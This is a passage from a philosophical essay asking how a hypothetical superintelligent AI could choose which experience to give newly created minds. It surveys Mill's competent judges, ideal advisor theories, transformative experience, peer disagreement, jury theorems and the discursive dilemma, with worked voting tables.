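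The AI could test how much this matters by repeating the calculation with many reasonable lists. Agony would always stay at the bottom, since everybody ranks it last. The order of ecstasy and absorbed work has already changed twice across lists of two, three and four states, so the AI would need some other reason to rank one above the other.

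## Appointing arbiters who have had both experiences

People who have tried both ecstasy and absorbed work could provide a reason to rank one above the other. So far all nine people have had a say, including any who have never known ecstasy and are guessing what it is like. The AI could instead defer to *arbiters*, people whose judgement of which experience is better has authority because of their experience or knowledge. This is common sense in ordinary life, where few of us would ask someone who has never eaten at a restaurant whether its food is good.

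### Mill's test

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861). His critics said a philosophy with no higher goal than pleasure was fit only for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He wrote that one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both give a decided preference" to it.

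Mill required the judges to know both pleasures equally well and to be equally able to enjoy them. They must ignore any feeling that they ought to prefer one of them, and when they compare whole ways of life, they must also ignore the consequences. If they disagree, the majority decides, and Mill allowed no appeal. If they would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of the other, he concluded that the first is so much higher in quality that quantity hardly matters.

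These conditions might change some of the nine people's answers. Anyone who ranks absorbed work first because it gets something done would have to set the results aside and say whether he likes the concentration itself, including the strain. If he thinks the results are part of what makes the experience worthwhile, the conditions exclude part of his case before he answers.

Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, treats the judges' verdict as evidence of which pleasure is better. Calling a pain intense doesn't make it intense, and Mill treats quality the same way. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, agrees, but mentions that Elijah Millgram takes seriously the idea that the judges' preference makes one pleasure better than another.

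If the verdict is only evidence, the judges can be wrong. Crisp thinks it is still reasonable to follow the majority, because it is more likely than the minority to be right. That is true if each judge is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. If trying ecstasy misleads all the judges in the same way, adding more judges won't correct the error.

### Judges who choose the lower pleasure

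Many people who have known both poetry and drink choose drink. Mill argued that they had lost the ability to enjoy poetry, often for lack of time or opportunity. He doubted that anyone who could still enjoy both had ever calmly and knowingly preferred the lower pleasure.

Mill may be choosing his judges by which experience they prefer. If choosing drink over poetry is enough to show that someone can no longer enjoy poetry, nobody who disagrees with Mill can qualify as a judge.

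Crisp's account of competence avoids choosing judges by their verdicts, at least in theory. He thinks a judge must have enjoyed both pleasures, and enjoyed them properly. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds her of a beautiful lecturer doesn't qualify, and neither does someone who would read Hegel only if the alternative were staring out of the window of a locked room. A person could meet both requirements and still prefer whisky to reading Hegel.

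Alan Ryan suspected that hardly anyone could qualify as an arbiter, because what makes a person good at one kind of pleasure makes him bad at the other. He thought that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can't tell how attractive debauchery is, and that a sensualist flicking through Hume can't tell how enjoyable philosophy is. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows are perfectly able to enjoy physical pleasures. No doubt they are, but they also chose philosophy, so they aren't neutral judges of it, just as marathon runners aren't neutral about whether running is better than lying on a sofa, even though they have done both.

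An AI could do more than Mill did to assess a candidate's competence independently of which experience he prefers. It could put him in quiet contentment, use his ratings at the time and his brain activity to find out whether he enjoys it, and do the same with ecstasy. If he enjoys both, his vote counts, whichever he prefers.

Two recent critics, Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp, argue that experienced people simply don't have the preferences Mill says they have. Most of us wouldn't give up sex for any amount of opera, or chocolate for any number of books. (Hauskeller has no quarrel with the idea that there are different kinds of pleasure, since eating when hungry does feel different from reading a good book.)

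Saunders replies that Mill never claimed that a higher pleasure always beats any amount of a lower one. He only said what we could conclude if the judges felt that way. Normally we weigh quality against quantity. Saunders compares this to a committee assessing the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who published one very important paper in 1963 and nothing else of note. The committee could reasonably prefer someone with many papers that are almost as good, but not someone whose papers are at the level of an average undergraduate's, however many there are. Similarly, someone who is getting tired of poetry after reading it for hours can sensibly stop for chocolate cake.

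Crisp goes further than Saunders. He would choose the pleasure of reading Jane Austen over any amount of the mild pleasure of a gentle massage. If ecstasy were better than contentment in this way, a short period of ecstasy would be worth more than a million years of contentment. Crisp admits that such jumps are somewhat puzzling. If we line up pleasures from the most bodily to the most intellectual, a small step somewhere along the line has to make an infinite difference.

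He also points out that "higher" is relative. He would take the taste of the cappuccino at his favourite café over any amount of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. So an AI has to ask about each pair of experiences instead of sorting them all into higher and lower. If Saunders is right about trade-offs, it also has to ask about amounts. For example, someone who prefers an hour of ecstasy to an hour of contentment may not prefer it to a month of contentment.

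Saunders agrees with Schaupp that a woman who chooses both books and chocolate over a lot more chocolate with no books may do so only because she likes variety. A fair test compares books alone with chocolate alone. Saunders thinks Mill was careless about this when he moved from comparing two pleasures to comparing two ways of life, such as those of Socrates and a fool.

The new minds will have only one kind of experience. People who have known ecstasy experienced it as an interruption to ordinary life, and may like it partly for that reason. A fair test would compare a life of only ecstasy with a life of only contentment, but no human has lived either.

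### How eligibility decides the result

Suppose the AI accepts shorter experiences as good enough, and finds that five of the nine people have had all three states. Three come from the group that prefers ecstasy, one from the group that prefers absorbed work and one from the group that prefers contentment. Ecstasy now wins both of its pairwise votes by 3–2.

Suppose also that ecstasy has changed two of the three people who prefer it in lasting ways. If the AI excludes those two, contentment wins both of its votes by 2–1.

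| Panel | E against A | E against C | A against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine people | 4–5 | 4–5 | 3–6 | C |
| Five who have had all three states | 3–2 | 3–2 | 1–4 | E |
| Three whom ecstasy has not changed | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | C |

If the AI excludes only one of the two, ecstasy and contentment tie at 2–2. In general, ecstasy wins only if more than half of the panel rank it first, because everyone else ranks it last. Absorbed work also needs a majority of first choices, because everyone else ranks it below contentment. On any other panel with an odd number of members, contentment wins. Changing the panel's membership can produce any of these results without anyone changing their vote, so most of the argument will be about who gets onto the panel.

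There is a decent case for excluding the two if contentment has felt flat to them ever since their ecstasy, because Mill requires judges who can still enjoy both pleasures. But ecstasy may have taught them what contentment had been missing all along, and the AI was looking for arbiters who had learned something from their experiences.

A superintelligence could try to find out why people who have had both experiences rate contentment lower. If contentment now gives them less pleasure than it used to, they are accurately reporting a state that the new minds won't be in, and the AI should discount their view of it. If contentment feels the same as before and they think less of it only by comparison, excluding them looks like choosing arbiters for the answer they give.

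The same check has to apply to every panel member. The member who prefers absorbed work may have become unable to sit still after years of demanding work, and the one who prefers contentment may have become so used to quiet that strong pleasure is unpleasant. Strictly excluding anyone whose experiences have changed them lastingly could leave nobody on the panel.

It would help to choose the rule for appointing arbiters before anyone knows how the candidates will vote. People can do that, but an AI that can predict every vote already knows which experience would win under each rule. Someone who doesn't know this would have to choose the rule for it.

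### Ideal advisors

If no actual person qualifies, the AI could work out what an imaginary one would say. Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in 1874, describing a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces this approach to Mill's judges and explains its appeal with everyday cases. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. A man who would love pineapple has no wish to try it. In both cases, what the person would want if they knew more is a better guide than what they want now.

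But a person's fully informed self has different needs from her own. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a hard theorem. That longing has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

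Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Because the informed self gives advice, philosophers call such accounts *ideal advisor* theories.

On most of these theories, the advisor's preference is what makes something good for the person, whereas Mill's judges, as Crisp reads him, provide evidence of what is good. (*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* contrasts the first view with the view that people's preferences are only evidence of what is good for them.) David Enoch asked in 2005 why anybody who believes that preferences determine what is good for us should bother with the extra information. We put fresh batteries in a watch so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it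 showed would be correct, even with flat batteries. By the same reasoning, if preferences determine what is good for us, they don't need improving.

Sobel replies that careful ice-cream tasters rinse their mouths between flavours and change the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. They do this even if their favourite flavour is simply the one they like best, because they want to respond to the ice cream and not the toothpaste. Information similarly helps people's preferences about lives respond to the lives themselves. This seems a good answer to Enoch's objection, though an AI that uses the advisor only as evidence doesn't need to answer it.

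Shemmer's own objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the advisor has to adjust for the difference between the two selves, and Railton gives no standard for doing it. An advisor who has developed a fine palate for wine shouldn't recommend expensive bottles to someone who can't taste the difference. But if the advisor decides this by asking how much the other person would enjoy the wine, we are relying on an independent idea of what is good for that person. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent has the same problem, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the advisor was supposed to define.

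### Living every life and forgetting it

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is "unworkable". He raised four objections to it. (His reply to Enoch came fifteen years later and is about a different objection.)

According to the "too many voices" objection, a woman's informed self at thirty may give different advice from her informed self at seventy. Choosing one age looks arbitrary, combining the advice requires deciding how much weight each self gets, and claiming that all her informed selves would agree requires a separate argument.

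Sobel thinks that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another as it would otherwise have been. Someone who remembers ecstasy can't have the contentment of a person who has never known anything stronger. So an advisor who lives the lives one after another will get the later ones wrong. Sobel's best remedy is for the advisor to forget each life before living the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But the advisor then judges every life from one particular outlook, and suddenly remembering a life is very different from having lived it. A year of contentment might seem dull when remembered alongside a year of ecstasy, although it wasn't dull at the time.

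Remembering all those lives at once might drive the advisor insane. We could insist on an advisor who stays sane, but anyone who could do that may be too unlike the original person to speak for her.

The "better off dead" objection is that the advisor has had experiences so good that an ordinary life may look to it the way life after severe brain damage looks to us. It might advise the actual person to die because of this contrast rather than because her life is bad. In the running case, an advisor who has just experienced ecstasy might think contented minds aren't worth creating, although those minds would have no complaint.

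In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist gwern sets out Sobel's argument step by step and finds that it depends on the premise that the advisor must never be wrong. Without that premise, an advisor with amnesia could still be useful even if it occasionally contradicted itself. The premise also seems to rule out every moral theory. For instance, a planet-destroying bomb might go off only if a certain computer program eventually stops, and no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Gwern also thinks that going mad and despising lesser beings are human failings that a well-built advisor needn't have.

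The reply about mistakes works better for an AI than for a philosopher. Sobel was attacking a definition of well-being, and a definition fails if it is only usually right. An AI only needs a reasonably reliable way of finding out what is good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* for this purpose in 2004. Under his proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

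On this more modest view, each of the four problems has at least a partial answer. Several versions of a person could vote and bargain, as in a parliament, though we would need a rule for settling their conflicts. If each version lived only one life, nobody would need amnesia. But then no version would have had both of the experiences it was comparing, and having had both was the reason for appointing arbiters. It also matters how the versions are selected. If most of the possible lives led to madness, a random selection would give the mad a majority.

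The contempt may come from a known bias. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose a life is worth 5 on some scale. For an advisor used to 9, it is a loss of 4, which feels like a loss of at least 8. For someone used to 2, it is a gain of 3. An AI could have the advisor rate the life itself, at 5, rather than the change. It should also tell the advisor how the life would feel to the person living it. An advisor who thinks a person's life is limited could recommend improving it instead of recommending death.

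Two graduate theses that gwern discusses lower the demands on the advisor in other ways. Stephen Campbell has the advisor compare lives two at a time, using points to resolve ties and circular rankings. He argues that the ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as a ranking of ice creams can. Anton Tupa denies that an advisor has to live a life to judge it, because he doesn't see how knowing what something is like amounts to evaluating it. If Tupa is right, an AI that understood the three states well enough might not need arbiters who had experienced them. That is hard to believe about ecstasy, because judging it is mostly a matter of judging how it feels.

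### Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a different doubt, that people might not care what their advisors want. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack empathy. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and will probably tell her to stop. She can ignore this advice, much as someone who hates chocolate can ignore the dessert order of an imaginary self who loves it.

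Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful insensitivity changes our tastes, unlike choosing between two ice creams, and a person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right kind of person for it. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no personality left on which to base a preference. Sobel, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), similarly argues that our limitations help shape our values, so an advisor without those limitations may lose the values too.

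Norlin points out that Rosati never proves that the chameleon is impossible, only that imagining it leads to puzzles. He also thinks that her objection doesn't apply to a more modest theory, in which the advisor knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing and no more. Beaulieu (1997) answers a related complaint, that the advisor can't help a person decide what kind of person to be, by counting her ideals among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the advice does connect with something she cares about. Sarch (2010) rejects five of Rosati's arguments for the underlying premise that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her in itself.

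Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks that full-information theories try to satisfy two conflicting intuitions. One is that my good depends on something in me, since otherwise it is unclear why I should take an interest in it. The other is that I judge better when I am better informed. But everything the advisor learns can take it further from what motivates me. Loeb adds that learning enough about the options could take several lifetimes. We could limit the advisor to the science of the person's own day, but then what is good for someone would change with each discovery, even if nothing about the person changed.

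The time that learning takes isn't a problem for a superintelligence, but the conflict between the two intuitions still is. The better an arbiter understands ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment, the less reason the nine people have to think of its verdict as their own.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and you would gain strength, speed and new senses, though you would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. All your friends, who used to be people much like you, have done it. They all love it and urge you to join them.

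Your friends have been both human and vampire, and all prefer being vampires, so they seem to be excellent judges by Mill's standard. Yet most people would hesitate to trust them, because the bite that gave them the experience may also have given them the taste for it. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if you can't know what it is like until you have had it and it changes what you care about. Only vampires know what being a vampire is like, but they no longer judge as humans do. She thinks having a child can be transformative too.

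Comparison with familiar experiences may partly make up for the lack of information. Zimmerman (2020) describes how people use it to predict whether they will like something new. A man who has never seen a yellow grape notices that it looks like other grapes, infers that it will taste like them, and expects to like it because he liked the others. Someone who has known several strong pleasures could make a similar guess about ecstasy. The guess gets worse the less ecstasy resembles anything he knows, and he can predict only whether he would like it with his present tastes, whereas the vampires' tastes have changed.

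Paul suggests that such a choice depends on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That is sensible advice for a person, but the new minds have no earlier selves to lose. The only problem for them is that anyone qualified to speak about ecstasy may have been converted by it. Shemmer considers an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence allows but doesn't require. He thinks the advisor's advice should count only if the advisor could justify it to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. An AI could ask the same of people who recommend ecstasy. If they can only say "you would understand if you had been there", the AI has learned only that ecstasy makes people recommend it.

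### Building an arbiter

A superintelligence could create arbiters instead of relying on those it finds. It could copy a person's brain into a computer, run the copy through ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment, and restore the original brain state between them. This would be an exact version of Sobel's amnesia. Or it could make three copies, give each a different experience, and merge their memories afterwards. Unlike people, the merged mind wouldn't misremember how long each experience lasted if it had complete recordings.

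A copy detailed enough to feel contentment can presumably also suffer, so an arbiter who had to live through agony to judge it would suffer. If copies are people, switching them off afterwards may also be wrong. The AI could avoid these problems by predicting the arbiter's verdict with a rougher model, if such a model can predict how someone would judge an experience without producing that experience.

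Even if the AI solves these problems, the merged mind needs tastes to rank its memories of the three states. Suppose the AI makes three copies of one of the nine people and has each copy live in a different state. Living in a state raises a copy's utility for that state to 1 and doesn't change its other tastes. The AI then gives the merged mind the average of the three copies' utilities. Averaging is less questionable here than usual because the copies all began as the same person.

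| Person the AI copies | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four who prefer ecstasy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| One of the three who prefer absorbed work | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One of the two who prefer contentment | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Each merged mind has had all three experiences, but if living in a state changes the copies only a little, the merged mind still prefers whatever the original person preferred. If living in a state changes the copies so much that each gives its own state 1 and the others 0, every number in the table becomes 0.33 and the merged mind has no preference.

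Real brains would be less predictable. Someone who had always dismissed contentment might try it properly and find that he likes it best, and the AI would learn something. The chance of a discovery like this is the best reason to build such an arbiter. But he would be learning what suits his own tastes, and a copy of someone else might find the opposite.

The AI could create an arbiter by blending all nine people's tastes into one mind. If it blended them equally on the 0-to-1 scale, the arbiter would value ecstasy at 4.0 / 9 = 0.44, absorbed work at 3.9 / 9 = 0.43 and contentment at 3.0 / 9 = 0.33. These are the equal-range totals divided by nine, and a different blend could produce a different winner. The AI would still be choosing how much weight to give each person, just as it would if it added up their utilities, but the choice would be harder to see inside a single mind.

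According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the standards by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. This suggests giving the arbiter the tastes of the new minds, since they will have the experience. But the AI chooses those tastes, so the arbiter would only recommend the state that the AI had built the new minds to like.

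## Resolving conflicts between qualified arbiters

However the AI chooses its arbiters, they may disagree. The five people who had tried all three states preferred ecstasy to contentment by only 3 to 2. Suppose two of them, Ruth, who preferred ecstasy, and Omar, who preferred contentment, can both still enjoy either state. Ruth is 80% confident that ecstasy would be better for the new minds, and Omar is 80% confident that contentment would be.

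### Finding out why they disagree

Ruth and Omar may disagree because they hold different factual beliefs. Perhaps she thinks ecstasy can stay equally strong for years, and he thinks it turns into agitation after a week. If neither has been in ecstasy for longer than an afternoon, both are guessing. A superintelligence could work out which of them is right, tell them, and ask them again which experience is better.

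They may also disagree because of how the AI prepared them. Suppose it had a copy of each person live in both states for a year, with Ruth's copy ending in ecstasy and Omar's in contentment, and each copy prefers the state it experienced last. The AI can repeat the test with the order reversed. If both copies change their minds, their first verdicts reflected the order more than the states. Differences in how long the arbiters reflect are harder to remove. If Ruth prefers ecstasy after a month of thought but contentment after ten years, somebody has to decide how much thought is enough, and more thought isn't obviously better.

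Finally, qualified arbiters may have different basic values. Ruth may think that how a life feels is all that matters, while Omar thinks a mind should also be able to notice the world around it. They could agree on every fact, go through the same preparation and still disagree about which experience is better.

The AI can find disagreements of this last kind by giving both arbiters the same facts and preparation and seeing where they still disagree. Some of the remaining disagreements may still come from faulty reasoning. Omar might say that noticing the world matters in itself when he has only learned to associate bliss with danger. The AI might be able to detect this by tracing the history of his opinion, though it would again need a rule for which histories to accept.

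### Whether equals should meet halfway

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between *epistemic peers*, roughly, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43, and your friend gets $45. In past disagreements, she has been right as often as you have. Christensen thinks you should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. You can't argue that she must be wrong because the answer is $43, since your calculation is what is in dispute. You need grounds independent of that calculation to judge which of you made the mistake.

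Sometimes you have grounds for trusting your own answer over someone else's. If you and a friend each worked out your shares of a bill in your heads, and she said $450, more than the whole bill, you could stick to your answer. Comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hadn't done it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the same position with a case about horse races. You and a friend judge the winners of many close races, and nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any results. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% confident each time, which is called the *equal weight view*.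 On this view, if Ruth and Omar are peers, they should both end up 50% confident that ecstasy is better, and neither would have anything to recommend.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose Ruth and Omar's shared evidence makes it only 20% likely that ecstasy is better. Omar has judged it correctly and Ruth has badly misread it, yet on this view they have to move equally far. Kelly also imagines two peers who err in the same direction. Their evidence supports 30% confidence in some claim, but one has 70% and the other 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view no matter how poorly they both reasoned.

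On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what we should believe depends both on the original evidence and on how other people have responded to it. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague she shows it to rejects it, but the proof is still very strong evidence. Other philosophers have also criticized views like Elga's and Christensen's, whose reception *More hope for conciliationism* describes as largely negative.

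The dispute matters less for an AI than for Ruth and Omar. Kelly accepts that peers' opinions should count equally when they are the only evidence we have, and an outsider who has never felt ecstasy is close to that position. If the AI had only the two verdicts, and no reason to think either arbiter more reliable, both sides of the debate would say it should weigh the verdicts equally. The AI has more evidence if it also has the arbiters' ratings from the time and recordings of their brains. Elga could accept some uses of this evidence too. He thinks you may favour your own answer if you already knew that your friend judges badly in hot weather and the day was hot. The AI could similarly discount Omar's verdict if he had a fever when he tried ecstasy.

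All of this assumes that the two arbiters are judging the same thing. Kelly and his opponents agree that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour their own. But if one thermometer is in the kitchen and the other in the cellar, both can be right, and the average of 70 may be wrong for both rooms. If Ruth and Omar use "ecstasy" for different states, the AI should find out whose ecstasy was more like the one it plans to give the new minds, rather than average their opinions.

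Disagreement about basic values is a problem for the equal weight view, as Elga recognises. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be less reliable than herself about abortion. Elga argues that if Ann set all the disputed questions aside, so little of her moral outlook would be left that there is no fact about how she would rate Beth's moral judgement.

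If Ruth and Omar disagree this deeply, Elga's argument doesn't require either of them to change their mind. It also doesn't show that an AI should give each of them a 50% chance of being right, because having no grounds for rating either arbiter is not a reason to rate them equally.

### When a majority is evidence

The panel's 3–2 vote might seem to break the tie between Ruth and Omar. The classic argument for trusting majorities is Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its assumptions. There are two options, and one of them is correct. Each voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and p is more than half. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its chance of being right approaches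 100%.

With three arbiters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

chance = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three arbiters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such arbiters, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. When arbiters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time with three arbiters and 36.7% with eleven.

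Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all three arbiters always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 70% of the time, just like each arbiter alone. Secret voting doesn't make them independent, because people who never speak to one another can still rely on the same misleading evidence or way of thinking.

Partly shared mistakes also limit what a large panel can achieve. Suppose that five times out of six, each arbiter is right 80% of the time. One time in six, something misleads them all, perhaps an afterglow that makes ecstasy seem better in memory than it was, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each arbiter is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right 76.4% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 5/6, or about 83%. A panel of copies of Ruth would gain even less, since whatever misled one copy would presumably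 almost always mislead the others.

Letting the arbiters talk to one another makes their votes less independent, because they then rely on the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves each person's judgement, though it can also spread mistakes. An AI could collect opinions before and after a discussion and look at what changed people's minds.

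Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the theorem extends to choices among more than two options. The most popular option in a large group is almost certain to be correct if people choose independently, with the same probabilities, and are more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If arbiters were choosing among ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment, it would be enough for each arbiter to have a 40% chance of choosing the best state and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others.

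### Giving better arbiters more weight

Some arbiters are presumably more reliable than others. Suppose that before consulting anyone, the AI thinks ecstasy and contentment are equally likely to be better. If an arbiter who is right with probability p chooses ecstasy, the odds in favour of ecstasy are multiplied by p / (1 − p). The factors for independent arbiters multiply together, so their logarithms add up. The best weight for each arbiter's vote is therefore

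weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An arbiter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.405, and five of them together get 2.03. So if the 90% arbiter chooses ecstasy and the five others choose contentment, the AI should choose ecstasy. The odds for ecstasy are 9 to 1.5⁵, or 9 to 7.6, which makes it 54% likely to be better. An arbiter who is right half the time gets no weight. One who is right 45% of the time gets a weight of −0.20, so his vote for ecstasy is weak evidence for contentment.

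When all the arbiters are equally reliable, opposing votes cancel and only the margin counts. If each of the five arbiters is right 70% of the time, the 3–2 vote makes ecstasy 70% likely to be better, the same as if the AI had asked only one. A 5–0 vote would make it 98.6% likely.

The AI doesn't know p, the probability that a given arbiter is right. Christensen's friends could check their sums with a calculator, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has an independent list of which experiences are better. Rough estimates of p aren't good enough in a close case. If the arbiter rated at 90% were actually right 88% of the time, her weight would be 1.99 and the other five would outvote her.

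The AI might try to work out reliability from how often the arbiters agree. Two independent arbiters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree on a question is

p² + (1 − p)²

Two arbiters who independently judge which of two experiences is better will agree 58% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, or if each is right only 30% of the time. Their rate of agreement alone therefore can't show whether they are good judges or usually wrong. Bad judges who share the same mistakes would agree even more often.

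A superintelligence could also test the arbiters on easy cases, such as whether a kidney stone is worse than an itch. Anyone who failed would be a poor arbiter, but passing wouldn't show much about how well someone compares ecstasy with contentment, because people who are reliable in general can still be wrong most of the time about a narrow group of questions. It could also trust the arbiters who agree with it about related questions. Elga thinks people reasonably do something like this in politics, where they give more weight to those who share much of their outlook, but an AI that did this would mostly be relying on its own judgment.

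There may be no p to estimate, because there may be no fact about which experience is better. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. Whether it holds depends on what makes an experience good. If goodness is a felt quality, as Hewitt believes, then one experience contains more of it than the other, and p is an arbiter's chance of detecting which one.

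If the better state is the one the new minds will like or prefer, the arbiters are making forecasts. A superintelligence could check those forecasts, but it would have little need for them if it could already predict how a mind will feel and what it will want.

If "ecstasy is better" only expresses Ruth's taste, there is nothing for her to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorems don't require moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that a society agreed on before the vote would do. But the AI is consulting arbiters because there is no agreed standard for choosing between these states.

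When nobody is right, a vote can still be a fair way to decide because it gives everyone an equal say. But there would then be no case for giving one arbiter more than five times the weight of another, because the extra weight was meant to reflect a better chance of being right.

### Voting on reasons

The AI could ask the arbiters for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and put the reasons to a vote. Suppose three arbiters agree that ecstasy is better than contentment if and only if ecstasy is more pleasant and pleasantness is what counts. They answer as follows.

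| Arbiter | Is ecstasy more pleasant? | Is pleasantness what counts? | Is ecstasy better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a procedure has to handle every consistent set of opinions and give everybody equal influence. It also has to decide each question only from people's answers to that question, in the same way for every question. No such procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions are connected like these. (The result is a relative of Arrow's theorem, with judgements in place of rankings.)

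The arbiters could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, in which case ecstasy wins, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case contentment wins. Which method is more accurate depends on what the arbiters are good at judging and on what the truth is. The table gives each method's chance of reaching the correct conclusion if each arbiter is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently of the other premise and the other arbiters.

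| What is true | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither premise | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the conclusion does badly when both premises are true, because an arbiter must then be right about both to reach the correct answer, and the chance of that is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. It does better in the other cases because an arbiter can be right by accident. Lena, for example, could wrongly deny that ecstasy is more pleasant and still be right that it isn't better. If each premise is equally likely to be true or false, the two methods are correct about equally often, at 80.7% and 80.9%. Voting on the premises seems preferable if the AI will have to justify its choice, since a verdict without agreed reasons is hard to defend to the people who lose.

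In this case the AI can do better than either method. Whether ecstasy is more pleasant is a factual question on most accounts, and the AI shouldn't leave it to a vote if it has better evidence. If ecstasy is more pleasant, Lena will change her answer and ecstasy wins 2–1. If it isn't, everyone agrees that ecstasy isn't better. The inconsistency disappears in both cases, but in the first the arbiters are still split 2–1 on whether pleasantness is what counts, which no measurement can settle.

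### Appealing to a higher arbiter

When Ruth and Omar can't agree, the AI could appoint somebody to decide whose verdict to follow. But if one candidate for that job favours Ruth and another favours Omar, the AI needs someone to choose between the candidates, and so on.

The appeals could go on forever or go in a circle, with Ruth and a judge vouching for each other. Otherwise they have to stop with an arbiter whose authority nobody higher has confirmed. Legal systems stop at a supreme court, which is a sensible way to end a lawsuit but doesn't make the court's final decision any more likely to be correct.

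The regress can be harmless if the higher arbiters average the verdicts below them. For example, Ruth and Omar put the chance that ecstasy is better at 80% and 20%. One higher arbiter gives Ruth 60% of the weight and gets 56%, while the other gives her 40% and gets 44%. If two more arbiters weigh those answers in the same way, they get 51.2% and 48.8%. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 12 and then to 2.4, so the AI can stop once further appeals would make no practical difference. But if the two arbiters at each level take opposite sides, the gap stays at 60 points however many levels there are. Even when the answers converge, averaging adds no new evidence about ecstasy, and in this example it produces a number close to 50%, which doesn't help the AI choose.

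Replacing the higher arbiter with a rule doesn't avoid the problem, because people disagree about rules too. Weatherson (2013) makes this point about the equal weight view in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Many philosophers reject that view, so if you accept it and consider them your peers, you have to become less confident in it. An AI that relied on the rule would need a reason to keep following it when arbiters disagreed about whether it should.

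### Weighing moral views

An AI that can't determine who is right could still choose between options by taking its uncertainty into account. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). For each option, the AI multiplies the value each moral view assigns to that option by the probability that the view is correct, then adds up the results. It chooses the option with the highest total, called its expected value.

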